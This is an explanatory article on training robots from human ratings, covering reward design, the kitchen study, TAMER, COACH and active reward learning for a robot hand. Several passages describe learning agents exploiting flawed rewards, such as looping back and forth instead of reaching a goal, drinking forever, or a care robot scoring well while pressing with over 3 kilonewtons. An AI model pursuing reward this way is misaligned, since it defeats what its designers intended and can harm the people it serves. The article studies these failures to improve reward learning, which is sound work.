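# Learning robot reward functions from noisy human ratings

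## Why robots are trained on human ratings, and the two problems this brings

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries something, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the score. Reinforcement learning had its early successes in games, which come with a reward function because they keep score. A robot that folds towels or hands someone a cup has no such score, and for many physical jobs nobody knows how to write a reward function. But people can watch the robot and rate how well it did. A program can then search for the reward function that best reproduces their ratings, and the robot can train on it. A reward function learned from data in this way is called a reward model.

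The idea has two weak points. People rate inconsistently, and a robot makes far more attempts than anyone has time to watch.

### One robot and one box

Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, set a robot arm with a five-fingered hand to pick up a small cardboard box. They put 350 grams of metal inside so that the hand could not succeed by crushing the cardboard or holding it loosely. The robot had no camera, only estimates of the force at each fingertip.

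An episode, called a rollout in many papers, is one complete attempt at the task. A trajectory is the record of the robot's states and actions during an episode, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, and it is the only part of the robot that training changes. For this hand, the policy was a rule for setting 15 finger joints; in many newer robots, it is a neural network that issues new motor commands many times a second.

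The reward function assigns a number to what the robot does. It can do so once, when the episode is over, or at every time step. In the second case the quantity that matters is the return, the sum of the rewards over the trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ is the reward at the second, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return, so anything the designer wanted but left out of the rewards has no influence on the result.

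### Why the numbers are hard to write

Suppose the robot earns 1 when the box is securely in its hand and 0 otherwise. This reward matches the goal well, but a robot that has just started learning fails nearly every time, and the algorithm can't tell from the zeros which attempts came close. Designers therefore tend to add partial credit for progress, but the formula can then reward behavior they did not intend. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, say that for many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem.

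Grasping is a good test of that claim because engineers have studied it heavily and have formulas for the quality of a grasp. One is "epsilon", the size of the smallest disturbance that would break the grasp. *Human-Guided Grasp Measures Improve Grasp Robustness on Physical Robot* (Balasubramanian, Xu and colleagues, 2010) compared two sets of grasps. Seven people taught a robot one set by moving its arm and hand into place, and GraspIt!, a planning program that uses measures like epsilon, produced the other. The robot then lifted each of nine household objects and shook it hard. The hand-taught grasps held in 91% of tests and the program's in 77%. Yet the hand-taught grasps scored about half as well on epsilon (0.10 against 0.19), and they also did worse on a related measure of the forces a grasp can counter. A robot trained to maximise epsilon would have had reason to prefer the grasps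 that dropped objects more often.

The sample was small, 74 grasps with five tries each, and people did not do better with every object. With a one-litre bottle, they succeeded 40% of the time and the program 65%. A likely cause of people's overall advantage was that they lined the wrist up with the object's long axis or at right angles to it, which none of the established measures captured. When the program's grasps happened to have the same alignment, they held 93% of the time.

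Daniel and colleagues met a simpler version of this problem with a reward they wrote by hand to compare with their learned one. It aimed for a certain total force across all the fingers. The robot learned to lift the box reliably in two of three runs, and by the end of the third it was succeeding in ten of 15 grasps. But it did not keep the box upright, because the total force is the same whatever the box's orientation, so the reward gave it no reason to. The researchers themselves call this reward naive. A designer with a camera could have added a term for orientation, but only after noticing that it was missing.

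Even people trained in reinforcement learning often write reward functions that favor the wrong behavior. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training in the field a toy problem in which a simulated agent moves around a small grid and must avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Of these participants, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least some layouts of the grid.

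One participant, for example, gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. This ranking looks sensible, but the algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards. An agent that stays at the water and drinks collects 0.3 on nearly every step, whereas one that sets off for the food may become thirsty on the way and start losing a point per step. The best policy is therefore to keep drinking and never eat. Most participants (83%) likewise judged how good each situation was and forgot that the rewards add up.

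Programs can now do much of the work of writing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes methods in which a language model drafts a reward function as code, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the result. It reports that these rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. However, they still miss some bad behavior. A simulated care robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On a humanoid benchmark, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped while facing backward scored comparably well. Automation speeds up the search for a reward,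 but someone still has to decide what counts as a good result.

### What people can give instead

A demonstration is an example of the task that a person performs on the robot, by moving its arm or by steering it remotely. The robot can copy the example, or an algorithm can work backwards to a reward function under which the example would score well (inverse reinforcement learning). Either way, the person must be able to do the task with the robot's body. Daniel and colleagues mention throwing a basketball as a skill that is hard to show this way, but much simpler tasks can be hard too. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), beginners with a standard display tried to put a mug in a box by remote control. They succeeded in only 320 of 600 trials, against 360 of 400 for experts, although they had all practised for at least ten minutes and succeeded 20 times before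 recording began. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports simulations in which every demonstration succeeded, yet differences in path, timing and angle of contact cut the robot's later success by 70 percentage points on average. Most people can't demonstrate well at first, but they can learn. On block manipulation, robots that learned from trained novices succeeded 63 percentage points more often than robots that learned from untrained ones.

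Comparisons require less of the person, who only watches two attempts and says which was better (some papers call this a preference). This takes no skill with the robot, and people are generally better at relative judgments than at absolute ones. But each answer carries only one bit of information. If the hand drops the box twice, a comparison can record that the second drop was slightly less clumsy, but not that both attempts failed. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) gives this limitation as one reason for using ratings.

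A rating is an absolute judgment of one attempt or segment, either a number or a class such as "good". Here too the person only has to judge, and they can express that everything so far has been bad, or that one attempt was far better than the rest. A rating can also carry more information. Daniel and colleagues cite a classic review by the psychologist George Miller, which estimated that people judging along a single dimension can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits, enough to distinguish about three to 15 levels. But the rater has to remember the scale, and "good" has to mean the same thing at the four-hundredth attempt as it did at the first.

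### The loop

Systems that learn from ratings mostly share one procedure:

1. The robot makes a batch of attempts with its current policy.
2. A person rates some of them. Each request for a judgment is a query.
3. A program fits the reward model to all the ratings so far.
4. The training algorithm improves the policy, with the reward model supplying the scores, and the robot goes back to step 1.

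Steps 2 to 4 match the general three-step recipe for learning from human judgments in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Returning to step 1 matters because an untrained robot is bad at its task. If people rated only its first attempts, the reward model would be trained almost entirely on failures and would have little information about what success looks like. As the policy improves, people rate its better attempts, and the reward model learns to distinguish good attempts from very good ones. Some systems instead have people rate a fixed set of recorded attempts, which works only if the set already contains good ones.

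A modified form of the loop is also used to train current general-purpose robots. *π∗0.6*, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence (2025), runs a policy on a task, labels each episode with its outcome, and trains a model on all the data so far to detect failures and predict how long the task will take. It then uses those predictions to improve the policy and can repeat the cycle.

### Noisy ratings, and few of them

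Rating noise is any difference between the rating a person gives and that person's considered judgment. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations* includes this noise in its model of feedback, y = f(x, ε), where y is the answer, x is the example and ε is a random disturbance. Some of the error is not random, because the way a person uses the scale can change over time, which is called drift. For example, a tired rater may grow stricter over an afternoon.

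Human ratings are more reliable for some questions than for others. In the study of reward design above, two of the researchers scored the same clips. Their scores correlated at 0.83 for whether the robot had completed the task, but only 0.54 for whether it had moved naturally, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than noise. Raters also make errors because they can't see everything that matters. Human judgments of completion tracked the benchmark's own score well on tabletop tasks (0.78) but poorly on care tasks (0.36), where success depends partly on contact force, which is hard to see in a video. The benchmark's score is also flawed, so rater error may not explain the whole gap.

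Ratings are scarce because people have time to rate only a small fraction of what a robot does in training. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots for 4 million time steps, enough for 80,000 non-overlapping segments of 50 steps, and showed people segments of this length as videos lasting a second or two. Volunteers gave about 14 ratings a minute in half-hour sessions, or about 420 ratings per session, one for every 190 segments. Rating every segment at that pace would take one person about 95 hours. A physical robot makes fewer attempts than a simulated one, but the person's time still limits how many can be rated, and nobody wants to repeat such a session for every new task.

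The reward model therefore has to generalise, because for every segment that a person scored, it must score 189 that nobody did. It can do this only by using their similarity to the scored segments. If firm, even pressure on all five fingertips earned high ratings, the model will predict a high rating for a new grasp with similar pressures, but it may be wrong about a grasp unlike any it has seen. A rating also doesn't show which part of the segment earned it. The model has to fit the rewards it predicts for 50 separate steps to a single number, and many different reward functions add up to the same total.

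Noise does more damage under these conditions. Suppose a person's scores scatter around their considered judgment with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. When a model can average over similar attempts, random errors partly cancel, and the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. That error is about 2 points with 100 ratings and 10 points with four, so four ratings each are too few to reliably distinguish two kinds of grasp whose true scores differ by 10 points. Averaging does not reduce systematic errors, however many ratings there are.

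Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, also argue that scarce labels destabilise learning in robots that adapt to individual users, and that noisy labels make this worse. In their simulations, 30 scripted users each labelled 50 or 100 segments as good or bad. Reward models that pooled labels from users with similar tastes generally led to better policies than models fitted to each user separately, and this advantage largely remained when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. Because no real people rated the segments, the experiment is better evidence that pooling helps than of how much scarce and noisy labels harm learning in practice.

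Pooling ratings requires many raters. In half an hour, one person working alone can rate either 420 different segments once or 210 segments twice. Rating more segments gives the reward model more of the robot's behaviour to learn from, but rating each segment twice gives it more reliable scores.

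## People rewarding a learning agent directly: the kitchen study, TAMER and COACH

The simplest way to use a person's judgments is to feed them straight into the learning algorithm as rewards, without a reward model. By the early 2000s several groups had taught robot dogs, game characters and a chat-room program this way, and most assumed that people give rewards the way a written reward function does. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested that assumption by having 18 people train a simulated robot and recording how they used its reward signal.

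### The kitchen study

The robot, Sophie, was a character in a video game and had to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them, moving the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Sophie began by acting more or less at random, while a standard algorithm called Q-learning estimated the return that would follow each action in each state.

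Participants could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment by dragging the mouse. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The algorithm ignored these clicks, and the researchers recorded them only to find out what people meant. The instructions said that participants could give feedback but could not tell Sophie what to do. Pay ranged from $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone afterwards. All but one of the participants successfully taught Sophie the task.

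But they did not use reward as the algorithm required. In reinforcement learning, a reward applies to something that has already happened. Of the 18 people, 15 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf and Sophie had done nothing with it to earn praise. They apparently meant "use this next". The algorithm credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done, so it misinterpreted sensible guidance and introduced an error into the data.

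People also praised more than they criticised. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most participants gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have concluded that criticism had no effect, because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

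Finally, participants changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the learner worked. The researchers had expected feedback to decline, but it increased over the first three quarters of the session, until some people were rewarding nearly every action. Several explained that they had noticed it was working. Many stopped using the object clicks after noticing that these made no difference. This was one small study of one simulated task, and a software error cut four sessions short, but all three habits appeared again in later experiments.

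### TAMER: predict the feedback, then choose the action with the most

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, interpreted button presses differently. They assumed that someone who praises a move in Tetris has already considered how it affects the rest of the game. Because the praise takes long-term effects into account, the algorithm doesn't need to add up future rewards. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict a person's feedback and picks the action it predicts will get the most positive feedback. An agent here is any program that chooses actions, with or without a robot body.

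Each cycle has four steps:

1. The agent acts. The person presses a key for praise (+1) or criticism (−1), or does nothing.
2. The program divides the feedback among the agent's recent actions, because people need time to react.
3. It compares the feedback with what its model, Ĥ(s, a), predicted for those states s and actions a, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If the person pressed nothing, it leaves the model alone, since they may have looked away.
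4. In the next state, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

The division in step 2 depends on how long people take to respond. In Mountain Car, a test problem in which a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press refers to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The action before it gets 25% of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

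Under step 4, the agent never experiments deliberately, but it usually doesn't need to. When the person criticises an action often enough, the action's predicted feedback falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries.

In Tetris, nine people trained agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best automatic methods of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people did better on average than a standard algorithm for the first five episodes, then a well-tuned version of the algorithm caught up. Human feedback helped agents learn in fewer attempts, which matters most on a physical robot, but it did not raise their final level of skill.

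In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER on a wheeled robot called Nexi. Knox taught it five behaviours, such as keeping a conversational distance from an object. One took 27 minutes of active training and the others took less than ten each. Nearly all the failed sessions came from a mismatch between what the trainer saw and what the algorithm recorded. The wheels responded late, so the algorithm could credit praise for a turn to the wrong action. The cameras sometimes lost sight of the object, and the robot went on acting as if the object were still in its last known place. The team made each action last longer and added an alarm for lost tracking. The study can't show how other people would do, because its only trainer had designed the system. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, by the same three researchers, adapts TAMER to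 also accept feedback on actions the robot is about to take. This gives people a proper way to offer the kind of guidance that people had tried to give Sophie.

More feedback does not always produce a better agent. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train Tetris agents. Some trainers saw a graph of how uncertain the agent was about each move, and others saw a graph of its scores. Both groups gave more feedback than trainers who saw no graph. Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave the most, but their agents played worse than those trained without a graph, while agents trained with the score graph played better. Li and colleagues explain this with the management saying "you get what you measure", since trainers tried to improve whichever measure they were shown.

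### How praise can teach a robot never to finish

TAMER ignores future reward, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This avoids the problem that human praise adds up in ways the trainer did not intend. However, it seems to give up an advantage, because an agent that maximises its return could work out for itself how to reach a goal.

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away, and the robot starts five steps from the goal. If it walks straight there, it earns 5 and the episode ends. If it steps forward and back for 100 steps, it earns 50 × 1 − 50 × 0.5 = 25. An algorithm that maximises total reward will therefore learn to step back and forth instead of reaching the goal, even though the trainer penalised every step away from it. The participant in Booth and colleagues' study whose agent drank forever and never ate made much the same mistake.

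Heavy discounting removes the problem. When the robot is one step from the goal, finishing immediately earns 1, while stepping back, stepping forward again and then finishing earns −0.5 + γ + γ², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.7 the detour earns 0.69, so finishing is better. With γ = 0.9 it earns 1.21, so turning back is better, and will be better again the next time the robot is one step from the goal. The two options are equal when γ is about 0.82. The kitchen study used 0.75, whereas values below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the reward.

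The trainer could also prevent the loop by punishing every step away at least as strongly as they reward a step forward, but people rarely do this. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. The participants judged single moves on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) to treats (+1). The researchers added up the judgments along a six-step loop that led up the path and back through the garden to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was +1.20. Of the participants, 92% also said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so by their own account they had created a loop that a dog would like. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward to comment on an action and don't think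 of it as something for the learner to collect.

This bias towards praise is widespread. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reviewed 46 earlier training sessions and found that 45 of the trainers had given more praise than criticism, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of them were training Tetris agents that could not clear even ten lines a game. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, had 14 people judge recordings of a real robot arm, half of which showed failures. People gave more positive than negative feedback whether the robot had a plain face (an average ratio of 1.71) or a cute one (2.65), though the difference between the faces could be chance (p = 0.061).

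A general excess of praise does little harm in TAMER, because adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the order of the actions unchanged. But if an agent adds up rewards until it reaches a goal, the same excess rewards it for taking longer.

### Varying the discount factor and the end of the episode

Knox and Stone tested this explanation in several experiments. They first took 19 models of human feedback that people had already trained in Mountain Car. They then had a standard algorithm maximise the predicted feedback at different discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, all but one did. These agents also collected more predicted praise than the ones that reached the top of the hill.

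The trainers had taught agents that ignored the future, so they might have given different feedback to agents that considered it. To test this, Knox and Stone ran a live experiment in which online workers taught a simulated robot to navigate a 30-cell grid whose shortest route took 19 steps. Each of 42 people trained an agent with one of five discount factors (0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1), and success fell as the discount factor rose. After training, the feedback models of 35 of the 42 people (83%) contained at least one loop with a positive total. Most trainers of the most far-sighted agents had shifted to giving more criticism than praise, which suggests they were trying to adapt, but this often wasn't enough.

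The researchers then changed the task so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start, where it could keep earning reward, instead of ending the episode. In the example above, a robot that keeps finishing and restarting earns 1 per step, against an average of 0.25 for stepping back and forth, so finishing becomes the better choice. With 107 new trainers, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1.

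Looking further ahead also had an advantage, because agents that did so learned something about where the goal was rather than mostly which way to turn in each cell. Of the 19 agents that had learned the route with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten cells that Knox and Stone chose away from the usual path. When an obstacle blocked that path, nine of the 19 found a way round, but no agent with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

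However, these results relied on a grid small enough for the program to recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per step. Knox and Stone also tried an algorithm that mainly updated cells near the robot, as programs for larger problems generally must. The median agent then took 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 before. Praise made familiar cells look valuable while unvisited ones stayed at zero, so the robot kept returning to places it knew. Knox and Stone advised staying with short-sighted learning for practical use.

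### COACH: feedback that depends on what the learner already does

TAMER also assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same feedback throughout training. Knox and Stone themselves doubted this, suspecting that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. Ho and colleagues saw signs of this in a second experiment, in which 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days and gave less praise for correct steps as the dog got better.

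MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested the idea directly. They told online workers that a virtual dog was already bad, alright or good at walking to a goal without crossing forbidden cells. For two episodes, the bad dog walked straight through those cells, the alright dog took a detour, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour, so its first step was identical in all three cases. On average, workers rated that step positively when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and negatively otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average rating was +9.8 for the bad dog, −18.3 for the alright dog and −10.8 for the good dog.

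The researchers model such feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from s onward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore positive when an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour and negative when it is worse. If three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 for an agent that nearly always takes the worst action. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5 and the best has one near 0, so praise for the best action should fade.

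The dog experiment only partly fits this model. When a dog whose earlier behaviour had been alright took its usual detour again, it did no better or worse than before, so the advantage was zero. Yet people gave it −18.3. They may have been comparing its route with the one they wanted as well as with its past behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the current policy, but weaker evidence that feedback equals the advantage.

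The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this model is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). In ordinary actor-critic learning, one part of the program acts and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected. In COACH a person takes the critic's place. After each action the program changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

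Here f is the person's feedback, α sets the size of the change, π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move the parameters to raise that probability. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps the update from favoring frequent actions just because they receive feedback more often. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

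To test COACH on a robot, one of the researchers used a game controller to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so the program applied each button press to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before that. The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. In one case, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence with a button that gave a stronger reward and applied it to much earlier actions. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

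With TAMER, the same robot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that combined several skills, and it kept losing things it had learned, because TAMER treats each piece of feedback as the correct value to predict. For example, a burst of key presses might raise the predicted value of staying still to 10, while the prediction for moving forward is 5. If the trainer then gives a single +1 for staying still, that prediction drops towards 1 and may fall below 5, so the praise causes the robot to move forward. The researchers deliberately produced this effect with the TurtleBot. In COACH, any praise makes the robot more likely to repeat the action. But the trainer was a co-author who knew which feedback suited the algorithm, so the comparison shows what is possible with COACH but is little guide to how well a newcomer would do with it.

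COACH also has a drawback when ratings are scarce. It adjusts the policy directly and keeps no model of the person's feedback, so it stops learning when the person stops giving feedback, and it cannot score attempts that nobody watched.

### What later systems kept

Most later work with human ratings has kept TAMER's central step of fitting a model to a person's judgments and using its predictions in place of those judgments. TAMER itself also stayed in use, for instance in a study in which 90 crowdworkers rated the same robot twice. But the later reward models are usually paired with an algorithm that adds up future rewards, which Knox and Stone had advised against. This is safer when people judge longer stretches of behaviour, as they now often do. Daniel and colleagues, for example, asked for one rating per grasp attempt. A trainer who judges single steps may never notice that they form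 a loop, whereas someone who watches a whole segment of a robot stepping back and forth can rate it as bad. Rating recordings also removes the need to guess which action a key press referred to.

COACH's observation that people's standards shift has held up better than its update rule. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) used live scores that 50 people gave to agents in three simulated games, and found that the same person often scored similar behaviour from the same agent very differently. They attribute this to standards that changed during training, although random noise could produce the same pattern. They therefore compare each score only with others from the same five seconds. Each window of ten scores yields 45 comparisons, and scores that differ by less than 5% of the range count as a tie. When the feedback was good, reward models trained on these comparisons led to better policies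 than models trained on the raw scores. Pooling the models of all 50 people improved the policies further, and in the harder games they beat policies trained on a reward written by experts. But no comparison directly links an early attempt with a late one, so the model can learn how much the agent has improved only through overlapping windows.

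## A robot hand that learned to grasp from a few ratings

With TAMER and COACH, a trainer watches the robot and reacts as it acts. Daniel and colleagues wanted their robot hand to practise mostly unobserved, with a person rating a grasp only when the rating was likely to be useful. Their method, active reward learning, uses a reward model that attaches an error estimate to each prediction, so the program doesn't have to request ratings for grasps it can already score well. In three runs of 150 grasps each, the person gave 6, 12 and 27 ratings.

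### Five numbers per grasp

The full record of a grasp, its trajectory τ, contains too many measurements to relate to a dozen ratings. The program therefore reduces it to a short list of features, o = φ(τ), which Daniel and colleagues call the outcome. For the hand, the outcome is the five fingertip forces, which the program calculates from the finger joint torques.

Predicting the reward from fingertip forces alone makes it much easier to learn, because the reward model only has to relate five numbers to a rating, even though the policy has to set 15 joints. However, the model always predicts the same reward for two grasps with the same fingertip forces, no matter how different they look to the person.

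### A reward model with error bars

The method treats each rating as the true reward of the outcome plus a random error:

rating = R(o) + noise, with noise ~ N(0, β)

The noise has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance β, so a typical error is about √β. If β is 400, ratings typically differ from the person's considered judgment by about 20 points.

A Gaussian process then estimates R from the ratings. This is a regression method that assumes similar inputs have similar outputs, and it returns each prediction together with its uncertainty. A formula called the kernel defines how closely the rewards of two outcomes are related:

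k(o, o′) = θ₀² exp(−‖o − o′‖² / 2θ₁²)

Here ‖o − o′‖ is the distance between the two outcomes. The prior variance θ₀² describes how widely rewards vary before any ratings. The length scale θ₁ sets how quickly the correlation between rewards falls with distance. That correlation is 0.61 for outcomes one length scale apart and 0.01 for outcomes three length scales apart.

For a new outcome o⁺, the predicted reward and its variance are

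μ(o⁺) = **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**r**

σ²(o⁺) = k(o⁺, o⁺) − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k** + β

The list **r** holds the ratings so far, and **k** holds the kernel values between the new outcome and each rated one. The matrix **K** holds the kernel values among the rated outcomes, with β added along its diagonal. The prediction is a weighted sum of the ratings, in which ratings of outcomes close to the new one generally count most. A larger β makes each rating count for less, which is how the model allows for noise.

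The variance starts at its prior value and falls when there are rated outcomes nearby. The final β accounts for noise in the next rating. The 2014 paper leaves this term out, so its σ describes uncertainty about the true reward. The longer version of the study, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), includes the term.

The ratings don't appear in the formula for the variance. If a person rates two nearly identical grasps +900 and −900, σ stays the same until the program revises its estimate of β. It does this after each round of queries by choosing the values of θ₀, θ₁ and β that make the ratings most probable, so nobody has to specify in advance how consistent the rater is.

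### From predictions to a better policy

After each batch of 15 grasps, the program uses μ to score every one of them, including those that nobody rated. It then improves the policy with an algorithm called relative entropy policy search. The policy is a normal distribution over the joint settings, and the robot draws one combination from it for each attempt. The algorithm looks for the distribution with the highest expected reward, subject to a limit on how far it may move:

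KL(new policy ‖ old policy) ≤ ε

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. To solve this problem, the algorithm gives each grasp i a weight

wᵢ ∝ exp((μ(oᵢ) − V) / η)

and fits a new normal distribution to the weighted grasps. V is a baseline, roughly the reward to expect in that situation. The program calculates η from ε. If one grasp has a predicted reward η higher than another, it counts about 2.7 times as much. A strict limit on the change leads to a large η, so the weights are nearly equal and the policy moves only a little.

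Small policy updates suit a reward model trained on few ratings because they keep new grasps close to ones the person has rated, where the model's predictions are most reliable. But the updates ignore the uncertainty in the predicted reward, so a doubtful high prediction changes the policy as much as a well-supported one. If that prediction is wrong, it can be corrected only by asking the person for more ratings.

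### When to ask for a rating

An acquisition function scores each outcome by how useful a rating of it would be. For the hand, Daniel and colleagues used the probability of improvement:

PI(o) = Φ((μ(o) − r\* − ξ) / σ(o))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r\* is the reward of the best rated outcome so far, and ξ is a small margin. The result is the probability that the outcome beats the best one by at least that margin. Acquisition functions come from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or effort to evaluate. These methods can usually evaluate the function at any point. The hand's program can't, because the joint settings that would produce a particular pattern of forces are unknown, so it chooses among outcomes that have already occurred.

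After each batch, the program goes through these steps:

1. It finds the recorded outcome with the highest acquisition value, including outcomes that already have a rating.
2. If the person has already rated that outcome, it asks nothing more until the next batch.
3. If not, it calculates σ(o)/√β, and stops unless this exceeds a threshold λ.
4. Otherwise the robot repeats the grasp and the person rates it. The program updates the reward model and returns to step 1.

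In simulation, stopping at step 2 led to equally good final policies with considerably fewer queries, even though the second-best outcome might still be informative. Step 4 requires an extra grasp for every query. If this repeat turns out differently from the original, the program pairs the rating with the wrong forces.

Suppose the prior variance is 1, β is 0.25 and λ is 1.3, and the robot keeps making grasps with practically the same fingertip forces. With the 2015 formula for σ, the third step works out as follows:

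| Ratings of such grasps so far | σ² | σ/√β | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 | 2.24 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 | 1.34 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.11 + 0.25 = 0.36 | 1.20 | No |

If the two ratings were 0.8 and 0.4, the predicted reward would be 0.53. This is slightly below their average of 0.6 because the model starts from a predicted reward of zero and adjusts it using the ratings. A new grasp passes the threshold again only if its forces differ from those of the rated grasps by more than about a quarter of a length scale.

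More ratings would reduce the first part of σ² but not the 0.25 that comes from noise, so the ratio can never fall below 1. The threshold therefore sets how large the model's own uncertainty must be, relative to the noise, to justify a query.

λ also determines whether the person ever rates the same kind of grasp twice. After one rating, the ratio for an identical outcome is always below √2, or about 1.41, whatever the prior variance and the noise. Daniel and colleagues set λ to 3 on the real hand. At that setting, the person never rates an identical outcome twice, so the model can average out noise only across grasps that are similar but not identical.

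### Tests with a programmed rater

To compare many settings, Daniel and colleagues replaced the person with a program and the hand with a simulated arm of five links moving in a plane. The arm had to reach a target, and its true reward was 1,000 minus 100 times its remaining distance. The program added normally distributed noise to this reward, with a standard deviation of 20, equivalent to 0.2 units of distance. The policy had 100 parameters. The reward model's features were the five joint angles, so it had to learn from the ratings how the angles relate to the distance from the target. They ran each setting ten times.

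They tried four acquisition functions, which led to similar final rewards but needed very different numbers of queries. The upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of σ to the predicted reward, needed especially many. Probability of improvement needed the fewest, but its final reward was slightly lower than the others.

Performance held up to a threshold of λ = 1.3. Raising λ to 1.5 roughly halved the number of queries but moderately reduced performance, and at 2 performance degraded. When the researchers changed λ by an order of magnitude, the arm failed to learn the task. They say they used the simulations to choose the settings for the real hand, yet its threshold of 3 is above the value at which the simulated arm began to do worse. The right threshold depends on how large the differences in reward are compared with the noise, so one chosen for one task may not suit another.

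The programmed rater was also easy to learn from, because its errors were only 2% of the top score and had exactly the form that the Gaussian process assumes. A human rater, who gave scores on a vertical bar on a screen, produced similar learning curves, which is some reassurance.

Bayesian optimisation could also learn the task without a separate policy search, by relating the 100 policy parameters directly to the ratings. It had not found a good solution after 50 queries, and active reward learning did significantly better from that point on. However, comparing the methods by number of ratings rather than attempts gives active reward learning an advantage. Direct Bayesian optimisation needs a rating for every attempt, so it made only 50 attempts in 50 queries, whereas active reward learning also practised many times between queries. The extra practice is worthwhile if the person has little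 time to give ratings and the robot has plenty of time to practise.

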